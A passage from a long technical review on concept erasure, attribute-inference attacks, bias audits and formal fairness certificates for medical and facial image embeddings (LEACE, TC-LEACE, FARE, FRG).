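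On the data used for fitting, patients with and without a tube then have the same average embedding within each diagnosis group. No other linear transformation achieves this while changing the embeddings less on average. In the two-number example, TC-LEACE keeps the information in the first number and discards the rest, which preserves all the information about the diagnosis.

The custodian needs both labels to fit the formula, but then applies one fixed transformation to every embedding. Eid and colleagues also erase within task groups, but they fit a separate transformation for each task label and have to predict the label to choose which transformation to apply. They train the encoder at the same time, which a hospital using somebody else's encoder can't do.

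| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detecting the tube** | | | |
| Attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attacker with the diagnosis, same-diagnosis pairs | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Linear attacker with the diagnosis, same-diagnosis pairs | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| **Detecting pneumothorax** | | | |
| Linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Neural classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

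LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax classifier's score by 0.176 and TC-LEACE lowered it by only 0.042, with almost the same conditional leakage. An auditor who looked only at the first row would choose LEACE, because TC-LEACE deliberately keeps the association that the diagnosis reveals anyway. After TC-LEACE, the classifier was also better at telling untreated pneumothoraces from images with neither finding (0.854, compared with 0.808 after LEACE), so its advantage doesn't come only from using the tube as a cue.

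The practical benefit is smaller than the drop from 0.176 to 0.042 suggests. A recipient who trains a small neural network on LEACE embeddings scores 0.897, higher than a linear classifier does on TC-LEACE embeddings. LEACE keeps linear classifiers from recovering much of the diagnosis but doesn't remove it from the embeddings, so TC-LEACE mainly helps recipients who need a linear classifier.

Neither method hides the tube well. The attacker's advantage over guessing within diagnosis groups was 0.370 before erasure and 0.267 after TC-LEACE, so about 72% of it remained.

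TC-LEACE should at least have stopped the linear attacker, but the attacker still scored 0.624, mainly because the custodian had too little data. In each round, the custodian had only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax from which to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues fitted TC-LEACE on the embeddings to be released, a linear attacker scored 0.502 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.483 among those with one. With LEACE fitted the same way, the scores were 0.564 and 0.530, so part of LEACE's linear leak comes from its target, and more data would not remove it.

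### A defence that increased the leak

In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) had proposed a different defence for chest X-rays. Their method uses linear regression to predict each number in the embedding from the sensitive attributes, then keeps only the prediction error. The custodian must therefore know these attributes for every patient in the release. In tests on one encoder's embeddings, the AUROC for predicting sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507, but the tests used only linear models to predict it.

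When He and colleagues applied this defence to the tube, a neural attacker who knew the diagnosis did better than on unprotected embeddings:

| Encoder | Unprotected | After orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

For a single yes-or-no attribute, orthogonalization is essentially the true-label version of LEACE, which, as mentioned earlier, can help nonlinear attackers. It shifts the embedding of every patient with a tube by the difference between the average embeddings of patients with and without one. Much of that difference exists only because patients with a tube are more likely to have a pneumothorax. In the two-number example, the first number originally doesn't help predict the tube once the diagnosis is known. After the shift, it is centred on −0.77 or 0.23 for patients with a tube, and on 0 or 1 for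 everyone else. If the noise in that number is small, an attacker can now use it to identify everyone with a tube.

Weber and colleagues designed the defence for age, sex and race, which are usually less strongly associated with a diagnosis than a tube is with pneumothorax. The shift would be smaller for these attributes, but an auditor should still test it with a neural network.

### The same tests on 85 pairs of facial attributes

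A single pair of attributes can't show how the results depend on the strength of the association. He and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with four general-purpose encoders on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs mentioned earlier, which has 40 yes-or-no labels. They chose 100 pairs of attributes in advance, with one attribute as the task and the other as the secret. Of these pairs, 85 had enough images for the tests. The strength of the association ranged from zero to 0.68 (smiling and high cheekbones). They formed their hypotheses on 20% of the people and did not look at the rest until the main experiment.

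After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label scored between 0.860 and 0.900 within task groups, depending on the encoder. Between 91.5% and 97.3% of the conditional leakage remained.

For most of these attribute pairs, an ordinary audit with a neural attacker would also have found the leak. Scores over all pairs of images were only 0.003 higher on average than scores within task groups, and 0.008 to 0.010 higher in the most strongly associated third of attribute pairs. Using a nonlinear attacker therefore matters for every release, and conditioning on the task matters most when the association is strong, as it is between pneumothorax and chest tubes.

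He and colleagues expected TC-LEACE to reduce how much worse linear classifiers do when comparing people who differ in the secret attribute, averaged over all 85 pairs. This gap did shrink, from between 0.011 and 0.014 to between 0.004 and 0.007, but the hypothesis failed because the reduction was not significant after correction for the study's twelve tests on these data. The p-values for the four encoders ranged from 0.014 to 0.039 before the correction, which would be significant if each were the only test, and from 0.056 to 0.109 after it.

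The pattern across pairs still fits the theory. TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the performance loss for the pair with the strongest association. It did very slightly worse than LEACE where the association was weakest, presumably because it removes two directions instead of one. These comparisons were descriptive, so they support using TC-LEACE for strongly associated attributes but don't confirm that it helps.

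### How far the hospital result reaches

The medical evidence comes from one pair of attributes at one hospital. The attacker was trained on some Dunedin patients and tested on others, whereas a hospital in a real shared project might have to apply its attack to images from different scanners. Because He and colleagues had explored the Dunedin images before fixing their hypotheses, these results are less independent than the ones on sealed photographs.

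The evaluation is weakest on the 170 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. These images account for 53% of the pairs in the conditional score, but each test set has only 34 of them. The attacker's validation sets had between one and nine, too few to choose between the linear and neural attackers by their scores within diagnosis groups. The choice was therefore based on scores over all pairs, which sometimes meant using the weaker attacker for the other two encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP. Their reported conditional scores after LEACE were 0.671 and 0.648, but the neural attacker alone reached 0.723 and 0.731. A custodian in this position should report every attacker's score separately for each diagnosis group.

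He and colleagues studied only yes-or-no labels and a single permitted task, and they offer no nonlinear eraser that works within task groups. If the hospital later also allowed recipients to look for rib fractures, it would have to recalculate the ceiling, divide its patients into four groups instead of two, and refit the eraser with even fewer tube images in some groups.

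## Intervention studies of whether predictions use what is encoded

The Dunedin embeddings revealed chest tubes, but a pneumothorax classifier built on them may or may not use that information. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for how collapsed the lung looks and one for the tube. A probe would find the tube easily, but a classifier that gives the tube number a weight of zero would make the same predictions if that number were removed.

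To find out what a classifier uses, researchers remove the attribute from the embeddings and measure how much the predictions change. If they keep the classifier fixed, the change reflects what it was using, but if they retrain it on the altered embeddings, the change reflects only what the new classifier couldn't replace with other information. Retraining is closer to what recipients of the embeddings do, and it can give a very different result. In the LEACE tests on biographies, retraining the profession classifier brought back most of the gap between men and women that erasure had removed.

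### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, introduced this kind of test to learn which grammatical information BERT uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from BERT's final vectors with INLP, which deletes the directions that successive classifiers use to predict the property. They passed the altered vectors to BERT's original word-prediction layer without retraining it. With unaltered vectors, this layer predicted the correct word 94% of the time, because the input included that word.

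Phrase boundaries were easy to read from the vectors but unnecessary for this task. A linear probe detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. When the researchers hid the word from BERT, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy had no detectable correlation with how much removal lowered prediction accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

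Deleting anything from a vector can hurt predictions, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. The first deletes the same number of random directions. The second gives the true labels of the deleted property to the prediction layer and retrains that layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property was enough to explain the drop.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the tests and got a very different picture with a more precise eraser. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any removal:

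| Property removed | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random directions, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

INLP used 779 projections to remove grammatical roles from BERT, which caused a loss of 85 points, but the same number of random projections caused an even larger loss. LEACE needed 41 projections, and the loss was 7 points. BERT's predictions do depend on grammatical roles, but most of the loss with INLP came from removing other information. An auditor who reports the loss from erasure without a random control can overestimate how much predictions depend on the erased information.

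### Shortcut or shared biology

A random control isn't enough when the attribute and the disease are biologically related. Glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, is more common in older people, and both glaucoma and ageing change how the nerve looks in a photograph of the retina. If removing age from the embeddings makes a glaucoma classifier worse, the classifier may have been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, which would lead it to flag healthy older people. Or the visible signs of glaucoma may partly resemble those of ageing, so that erasing age also erases signs of the disease.

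*Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) separates these explanations by comparing sick and healthy patients of the same age. Suppose 80% of glaucoma patients and 30% of healthy people are over 60. Age group alone then gives an AUROC of 0.75. If every glaucoma patient is paired with a healthy person of the same age, age gives 0.5, and a classifier gains nothing by using it as a shortcut. Any signs that glaucoma shares with ageing are still in the images, so erasing them should still worsen the classifier's performance.

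The test has six steps:

1. Train a logistic regression on frozen embeddings to predict the disease, and measure its AUROC on other patients.
2. Calculate the difference between the average embeddings of men and women, and between those of people aged 60 or over and everyone else. Delete both directions, retrain the classifier and record the loss in AUROC.
3. Pair each image that shows the disease with one that doesn't, from a patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Set the other images aside.
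4. Repeat the first two steps on the pairs.
5. Shuffle the ages and sexes among the patients, delete the directions calculated from the shuffled values, and retrain. Do this 20 times and subtract the average loss from the loss in step 4. The result is the extra loss.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with 20 different random pairings.

The shuffled control is stricter than deleting arbitrary directions. The averages of two random groups tend to differ most along the directions in which embeddings vary most, so deleting those directions removes more information. In one test on an early layer of DINOv2, erasure lowered the performance of a classifier for enlarged hearts by 0.023, even after matching on age. Erasing shuffled ages and sexes lowered it by 0.024, so the first drop is not good evidence of shared biology.

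### Results on retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Sharma tested three encoders on retinal photographs and three on chest X-rays. Before matching, erasing age and sex lowered diagnostic AUROC in all 12 combinations of encoder and diagnosis. The table gives the largest loss among the three encoders in each case:

| Diagnosis and dataset | Pairs matched on age | Loss, all patients | Extra loss, matched on age | Extra loss, matched on age and sex |
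|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | 79 | 0.090 | None | Not tested |
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | 316 | 0.022 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Enlarged heart, NIH ChestX-ray14 | 1,496 | 0.026 | 0.008 | Under 0.001 |
| Fluid around the lungs, NIH ChestX-ray14 | 3,033 | 0.022 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

The largest drop in AUROC came from DINOv2 on PAPILA, a small dataset whose healthy volunteers are younger than its patients. The AUROC fell by 0.090 when Sharma deleted the two directions and by 0.124 with LEACE. After matching, deleting the two directions changed the AUROC by −0.003 to +0.012, depending on the encoder. The classifiers could still detect glaucoma in the matched eyes, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.80.

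Matching on age alone would have been misleading for enlarged hearts. All three encoders still had an extra loss in at least 18 of the 20 pairings, and this loss disappeared only when Sharma also matched on sex. An auditor therefore has to match on every attribute that the erasure removes. Even then, unrecorded differences, such as which scanner took the image, can produce a false result.

The amount of age information in an encoder's embeddings didn't predict how much its classifier relied on that information. On PAPILA, a linear probe explained 65% of the variation in age from the embeddings of RETFound, a retinal encoder, and 34% from DINOv2's. Yet erasing age reduced the glaucoma classifier's performance more on DINOv2 (by 0.090) than on RETFound (by 0.057). On ODIR-5K, where age is only weakly associated with glaucoma, the DINOv2 classifier's performance fell the least of the three.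 Reliance depends heavily on how age and disease are associated in the recipient's training data, which the custodian may never see.

### Checks with planted answers

Finding no shared biology is weak evidence that none exists unless the test would have detected it. To check this, Sharma altered real embeddings and labels to create cases with known answers.

Sharma strengthened the shortcut by keeping all the glaucoma images in ODIR-5K and choosing younger healthy controls, which widened the average age gap from 5.3 to 9.3 years. For RETFound, the ordinary loss from erasure rose from 0.030 to 0.058, but the extra loss after age matching barely changed (0.006 and 0.005), so the test was correctly not affected by the added age gap.

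To imitate shared biology, Sharma shifted the embeddings of sick patients towards those of older people. A shift of half a standard deviation produced an extra loss of 0.024 for enlarged hearts, far above the real result. On the retinal images the extra loss was only 0.007, although the ordinary loss from erasure had reached 0.125. The retrained classifier had recovered most of the deleted signal from correlated numbers. In another version, Sharma made the disease label depend on the embedding's position along the age direction, and the test detected nothing.

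The test also wrongly reported shared biology in three of six DINOv2 trials in which Sharma had planted a pure age shortcut, with extra losses of up to 0.005. Sharma takes 0.005 as the smallest effect the test can resolve. On retinal images, the effect of even the large planted overlap was barely above that limit, so Sharma's conclusion that shortcuts best explain every loss is better supported for enlarged hearts than for glaucoma.

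PAPILA is the weakest case because the matched classifiers were trained and tested on only 158 eyes. At an earlier layer of DINOv2, the change after matching was close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from a loss of 0.033 to a gain of 0.029. Sharma separately divided the patients into three age bands and found that 0.034 of DINOv2's 0.090 loss arose within the bands, where a shortcut should matter less. The bands are wide, so some of that 0.034 could still come from age. There is good evidence that age differences explain most of the PAPILA loss, but a modest biological overlap remains possible.

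Sharma is the study's only author and used language models to help write the analysis code. The three datasets, the code and its saved outputs are all public, so another team can check the calculations. Running the test on a larger glaucoma dataset with a strong age imbalance would be more useful, because the main result has the least data in that setting.

### How fine-tuning can undo an audit

A recipient who has the encoder's weights may fine-tune it (continue training it on new data), which changes the embeddings. Sharma fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 blocks of layers together with a glaucoma classifier, three times on each retinal dataset.

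| | PAPILA, frozen | PAPILA, fine-tuned | ODIR-5K, frozen | ODIR-5K, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for glaucoma | 0.826 | 0.827 to 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.910 to 0.912 |
| Correlation between score and age in eyes without glaucoma | 0.26 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Fall in AUROC when tested only on age-matched eyes | 0.042 | 0.097 to 0.111 | 0.012 | 0.011 |

On PAPILA, fine-tuning left the overall AUROC almost unchanged but made the glaucoma score depend much more on age. Neither an audit of the frozen encoder nor a check of the fine-tuned model's overall performance would have revealed this. On ODIR-5K, fine-tuning improved detection, and the improvement held among people of the same age. The datasets differ in both size and age imbalance, so we can't tell from this experiment which of these explains the different results.

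A custodian who releases only embeddings avoids this problem, because recipients can't change the encoder. But they can still train a nonlinear classifier. After LEACE, a small neural network predicted from RETFound's ODIR-5K embeddings whether someone was 60 or over, with an AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.722 before erasure. The linear interventions in this section therefore can't rule out that a recipient's neural network uses age.

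### Missed disease and membership

Erasure can also test whether unfair predictions and privacy risks have the same cause. Askari and Golnari tested this on the chest X-ray embeddings described at the start. They mainly measured unfairness by how often a classifier labelled sick patients as having no finding, comparing other age groups with the largest one.

| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after LEACE | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after LEACE |
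|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra missed disease, under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Extra missed disease, 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |
| Membership inference, AUROC | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

These results are for neural classifiers. They are consistent with the classifiers using youth as a sign of health, which would lead them to miss disease in young patients. Erasure lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02 and did not help every group. With BiomedCLIP, the rate of missed disease in patients aged 80 and over went from 2.7 points below the largest group's rate to 3.5 points above it. The gap between Black and white patients also seemed to halve with BiomedCLIP, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. The intervals for all these changes are based on only three training runs.

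Membership inference hardly changed. This agrees with the 72 equivalence tests on CheXpert mentioned earlier, where the margin was ±0.1 around zero and the largest correlation was 0.035. Those tests reuse the same pool of 15,000 patients, three attributes and three encoders, so they are far from 72 independent confirmations.

The erasure evidence is weaker for neural classifiers. After LEACE, a neural probe still predicted sex from RAD-DINO embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994, so a neural classifier could still use nearly all of that information. The test is more direct for linear classifiers. Their exposure was again almost unchanged (0.694 before and 0.695 after on RAD-DINO), but that result comes from a single run.

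Training length had a much larger effect. A network with 512 hidden units had a membership AUROC of 0.694 after five passes through the RAD-DINO training data, matching a linear classifier, and 0.907 after 30 passes. Its diagnostic AUROC was 0.770 in both cases. Patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual embeddings tended to be more exposed. A custodian can advise recipients to stop training early to reduce this exposure, but changing the demographic content of the embeddings is unlikely to have the same effect.

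### Differences between groups without an intervention

Many audits compare groups without removing anything. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) compared the Google Health encoder introduced at the beginning with a network trained end to end on CheXpert to detect disease. They used 127,118 CheXpert images from 42,884 patients.

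They reduced each set of embeddings to its main directions of variation and tested whether values along those directions differed by sex or race. In the first three directions, which mostly reflected disease, 10 of 12 comparisons showed significant differences for the Google encoder and 4 of 12 for the network trained on CheXpert. They then trained three classifiers of different sizes on the Google embeddings and scored them by the share of sick patients detected minus the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged. For fluid around the lungs, the score for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average across groups. For recognising images with no finding, the score for women was 6.8% to 7.8% below average. The disparities were smaller with the CheXpert network.

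Glocker and colleagues adjusted the test sets for differences in age, race and disease rates, so the gaps are credible evidence of unequal performance. But the gaps don't establish that the encoded sex or race caused it. The Google encoder had never been adapted to CheXpert, most of its training X-rays came from India, and its classifiers did worse overall. Any of these could produce uneven errors. Strong encoding can also occur without a gap. In Askari and Golnari's results on CheXpert, sex was almost perfectly predictable from RAD-DINO embeddings, but the difference in missed disease between men and women was close to zero.

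### Bias scores before and after training

Language researchers have tested a related shortcut, in which auditors score the bias in an encoder and assume that the score predicts bias in whatever people build with it. WEAT, a common bias score for word embeddings, measures whether career words, for example, are closer to male words than to female words, compared with family words.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, deliberately raised and lowered the bias in embeddings. They froze each version of the embeddings, trained new systems on it, and measured the systems' errors. The tasks were working out whom a pronoun refers to and detecting hate speech in English or Spanish. Across hundreds of systems, the embeddings' bias, as measured by WEAT, did not reliably correlate with bias in the systems' errors. WEAT tracked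 bias moderately well in the pronoun task with one type of embedding, but most conditions showed no correlation or a negative one.

Part of the problem was that the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. A WEAT list might compare maths with the arts, while the pronoun test was about doctors and secretaries. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, took the words for the score from the test data and found moderate to high correlations with some measures of bias in the finished systems, but little or none with others. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) likewise found that a bias score that had correlated strongly with later behaviour stopped doing so (r² = 0.025) when the researchers calculated it on a different dataset. A custodian who doesn't know the recipient's task can't match the two measures.

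Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, intervened on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and then fine-tuned it to predict occupations from biographies. Without any intervention, the more RoBERTa associated an occupation with women, the more readily the fine-tuned classifier tended to recognise women in that occupation (correlation 0.43). But reducing RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning hardly changed the classifier, which remained 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon described as "he" as one described as "she". The share of women in each occupation in the fine-tuning data explained most of the remaining variation. But balancing the numbers of men and women in that data didn't help, probably because the biographies still described them differently.

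Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights, so these results may understate how much bias carries over when the encoder stays frozen. Prompting is closer to using a frozen encoder because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found correlations of at least 0.94 between a model's gender bias before and after prompting in a pronoun task, and at least 0.69 for religious bias in question answering. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently. An auditor who finds bias in a frozen encoder therefore has reason to look for it in the finished system. However, a high correlation doesn't establish that removing the bias from the encoder would remove it from the system, since Steed and colleagues found that the recipient's own data can reintroduce it.

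## Mathematical guarantees for unknown uses

Recipients and attackers can choose which attributes to infer after the release, so a custodian would ideally want a mathematical limit on what the embeddings reveal that covers every attribute and every attacker. A strict limit of this kind is usually impossible for useful embeddings. Researchers have found guarantees for one named attribute at a time, but these require either very simple embeddings or an assumption that the custodian can't check.

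### The least-privilege theorem

Security engineers follow a principle of least privilege, under which each user of a system gets only the access that the job requires. Stadler and colleagues asked whether an encoder could follow it too, by revealing the permitted label W and nothing else. Their main definition is a version of the ratio described earlier that counts only what the embedding E adds to W. An encoder satisfies it with parameter γ if, for every attribute Z,

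(best accuracy at guessing Z from E and W) / (best accuracy from W alone) ≤ 2^γ

Their theorem assumes that labels are never certain, so P(W = w | X = x) is above zero for every input x and label w. An encoder that satisfies the definition then also satisfies

(best accuracy at predicting W from E) / (accuracy of the most common answer) ≤ 2^γ

Suppose the embedding raises accuracy at the permitted task from 50% to 90%, a ratio of 1.8. Then, however the embedding was trained, an attacker who already knows W can guess some attribute at least 1.8 times as accurately with the embedding as without it.

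The proof uses maximal leakage, which is the largest such gain over all attributes. It assumes a finite number of possible inputs and embeddings.

1. For an attacker who doesn't know W, the largest ratio is the sum, over all embeddings e, of the highest P(e | x) for any input x. If each input always gets the same embedding, this sum is simply the number of different embeddings.
2. The encoder sees only the input, so the gain in predicting W can't exceed this maximum.
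3. For an attacker who knows W, the formula is the same except that it considers only inputs that could have that label.
4. If labels are never certain, every input could have every label, so knowing W rules nothing out. The maximum is the same as in step 1, and by step 2 it is at least the gain in predicting W.

The assumption is reasonable for many diagnoses, because an X-ray rarely determines the diagnosis completely. If W is a fixed function of the input, the custodian can release W itself, which reveals nothing beyond W. If the input leaves W uncertain, an encoder can release only a prediction of W. Anyone who knows the true diagnosis can then learn from the prediction whether the patient's image looks typical for it.

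### Whether the worst attribute matters

One objection is that the leaked attribute may be one nobody cares about. Suppose half of all X-rays look diseased, the true diagnosis matches the appearance 90% of the time, and the embedding is a single bit that records the appearance. The embedding raises accuracy at predicting the diagnosis from 50% to 90%. An attacker who knows the diagnosis can already guess the appearance with 90% accuracy, so the embedding raises that accuracy only to 100%, a ratio of 1.11.

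The attribute with the largest ratio is an artificial number assigned to each patient. Patients whose appearance matches the diagnosis get a random number from 1 to 9, and everyone else gets a 10. Someone who knows only the diagnosis guesses this number correctly 10% of the time, and someone who also has the embedding does so 20% of the time. The ratio is 2, but guessing a random number harms nobody. Stadler and colleagues' construction also uses random numbers, to divide the inputs into equally likely pieces.

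The guaranteed leak can also be small. In the Dunedin data, 83% of images show no pneumothorax, so even a perfect classifier would have a ratio of only 1.2. The theorem then implies only that some attribute becomes 1.2 times as easy to guess. A rise in the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 1.2% would satisfy it.

The theorem therefore shows that embeddings can't be useful and reveal nothing else, but it doesn't prove that they reveal anything harmful. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the trade-off might be milder for a narrower class of attributes, such as those an attacker could identify efficiently. But nobody can list every attribute that might matter later, so relying on a narrower class is risky for a custodian.

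Their experiments are better evidence about attributes people do care about. They took 12 attributes from a set of 13,143 face photographs, trained small networks to predict one attribute at a time, and tried to infer the others from the embeddings. The attacker always knew the task label. For every task, the gain for at least one other attribute was larger than the gain for the task itself. Embeddings from a network trained to detect smiles made it easier to tell whether a person was white, and those from a network trained to detect oval faces revealed much about gender.

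Next, Stadler and colleagues used gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. Its leakage fell, but in every case the attacker could find another attribute with a larger gain than the task, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. In records of Texas hospital patients, they also found an attribute with a larger gain than the task when they hid nothing. In census records, two of the four attributes tested still had larger gains than the task after the model was trained to hide sensitive information.

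In the photograph experiments, each network hid only one attribute. The theorem doesn't prevent a custodian from hiding every attribute on a short list, so a guarantee for a single named attribute is still possible.

### From the best attacker to a limit on unfairness

The limit on the demographic parity gap described earlier covers a named attribute with two groups. It holds because anyone can use a classifier's answers as guesses about the attribute. If B is the best possible attacker's balanced accuracy, then for every classifier

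gap ≤ 2B − 1

No smaller limit would be valid, because a recipient could use the best attacker as the classifier. An upper limit on B would therefore restrict both disclosure and this kind of unfairness.

A probe gives only a lower limit on B. Testing the probe on more people measures its accuracy more precisely but doesn't show how well a better attacker could do, so such testing can't certify the embeddings.

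### Counting people in cells

FARE, the method of Jovanović and colleagues, allows only a few different embeddings so that a limit on B can be calculated. It sorts people into a fixed number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same embedding. An attacker's best strategy is then to guess, for each cell, the group whose members are more likely to fall into it.

Here is a simplified version with three cells:

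| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of non-smokers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share of smokers | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Best guess | Non-smoker | Smoker | Smoker |

The attacker correctly classifies 50% of non-smokers and 35% + 25% = 60% of smokers, so B = 0.55 and the largest possible gap is 0.10.

In practice, the custodian has to estimate the shares from a sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a share measured on n people is wrong by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For all six shares to be within t of the truth with 95% probability, it is enough that each has an error probability of at most 0.05/6. With 1,000 people per group, t is about 0.052. Adding this margin to the larger share in each cell gives

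2B − 1 ≤ 0.10 + 3 × 0.052 ≈ 0.26

With 10,000 people per group, t falls to 0.017 and the limit falls to about 0.15. A more careful calculation, which uses the fact that each group's shares add up to 1, would give limits of 0.20 and 0.13.

FARE builds its cells with a decision tree, which repeatedly splits people by a single feature, such as whether they are over 24. It prefers splits that help predict the task label but leave each cell with a similar mix of groups. It then calculates the certificate in three steps, which together have at most a 5% chance of error:

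1. Estimate how common each group is overall, with a confidence interval.
2. Using people who played no part in building the tree, calculate an upper limit on the attacker's success in each cell.
3. Using a third set of people, average these limits according to how common the cells are, and add a Hoeffding margin.

The result requires no assumption about the shape of the data or the recipient's classifier, but the samples must come independently from the population in which people will use the embeddings.

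### Certificates on real data

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on health insurance records. The task was to predict a score that summarises a patient's other illnesses, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient was over 60. With one set of embeddings, accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 68% for always giving the more common answer. The measured gap was 26.2 points, and the certified upper limit was 39.1. They then trained 24 other classifiers on the same embeddings, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and every gap stayed below that limit.

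A certificate of 39.1 points still allows an attacker to predict the age group with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.70. Using fewer cells can make the gap much smaller. On US census records, embeddings with only six possible values allowed 75.1% accuracy at predicting income, compared with 68% for always guessing the most common answer, and the measured gap between men and women was half a point.

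More cells preserve more information but make the certificate looser. In one series of tests, raising the maximum number of cells from 3 to 50 increased accuracy from 78.6% to 81.2%. The certificate rose from 13.8 to 30.3 points, even though the measured gap fell from 8.1 to 5.8 points. The certificate loosens partly because each cell contains fewer people, which makes its estimates less certain.

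Reuse for new tasks was difficult too. On five health tasks that FARE hadn't seen in training, the certificates ranged from 12 to 73 points. On one task, predicting arthritis and related conditions, accuracy was 74.4% using embeddings with a certificate of 55 points, but only 69.5% using those with a certificate of 12 points.

### Why rich embeddings escape the method

An ordinary encoder gives nearly every X-ray a different vector, so nearly every patient would have their own cell. A custodian can't estimate the proportion of smokers in a cell from one person. In the simplified method above, even 50 cells and 10,000 people per group would add a margin of more than 100 points, which makes the limit meaningless. FARE's own calculation is more efficient, but there would still be too few people per cell.

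A custodian could sort existing embeddings into clusters and release only each patient's cluster. Jovanović and colleagues tried this kind of clustering directly on census records, with 2 to 500 clusters. The certificates were valid, but they and the measured gaps were much worse than FARE's because the clustering did not use the sensitive attribute. Releasing only clusters also discards most of the information that makes embeddings reusable. With 200 clusters, the release would carry less than 8 bits of information per patient.

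A certificate for attackers who know the diagnosis needs even more data. Jovanović and colleagues show that the same procedure works within each task label, which would limit conditional leakage. But the Dunedin data contain only 170 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, so the Hoeffding margin for each share in the three-cell example would be about 13 percentage points in that group.

### Confidence without cells

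*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) proposed FRG, a framework that allows continuous embeddings. The custodian chooses the largest acceptable gap, ε, and an acceptable chance of failure, δ. FRG trains a candidate encoder on one part of the data and tests it on another. If the test can't establish with confidence 1 − δ that the gap is at most ε, FRG returns no encoder. It doesn't test a second candidate, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

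In this version, the test relied on mutual information. If an embedding contains few enough bits about Z, no classifier can have a gap above ε. Mutual information is too hard to calculate directly, so FRG used an upper bound that it could estimate from samples.

The guarantee was too cautious to be of much practical use. On census records with ε = 0.2, the encoder kept the measured gap near zero, but classifiers trained on its embeddings predicted income relatively poorly. Luo, Hoag and Thomas therefore relaxed the information limit for their main comparisons. The strict limit was 0.0044 for a gap of 20 points, while the relaxed limit was 0.32, even though the target gap was only 8 points. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds with the relaxed limit.

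The successor, by Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, replaces the information limit with an attacker:

1. Train a candidate encoder to preserve information while keeping the estimated gap below ε.
2. Train a separate network to predict Z from the candidate's embeddings.
3. Run this attacker on held-out people and calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often it answers "yes".
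4. Release the encoder only if the whole interval lies between −ε and ε.

FRG was tested on census, income and health insurance records, with 20 training sets for each setting and δ = 0.1. The gap exceeded ε in at most 10% of runs, and FRG returned an encoder in at least 90%. Five of the six earlier methods exceeded the limit more often on at least some tasks, especially when the classifier was trained to predict the sensitive attribute. FARE also stayed within the limit, but its certificates were often several times larger than ε. FRG tended to allow better predictions than FARE, particularly when ε was small.

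The new guarantee assumes that the attacker in step 2 is the best possible. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate this attacker with a trained network. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for how much better a different attacker might do. If the network's true gap is 5 points and the interval's upper end is 8, FRG can pass an encoder that would let a better attacker reach a gap of 30 points.

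FRG is in effect a careful probe audit with a release rule. It is useful, but it has the weakness that Jovanović and colleagues designed FARE to avoid. The experiments can't show how serious this weakness is, because the classifiers that checked the guarantee were neural networks similar to the attacker. Twenty runs are also too few to verify a 10% failure rate, since the true rate could be as high as 14% even if none of them fails.

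### When the population changes

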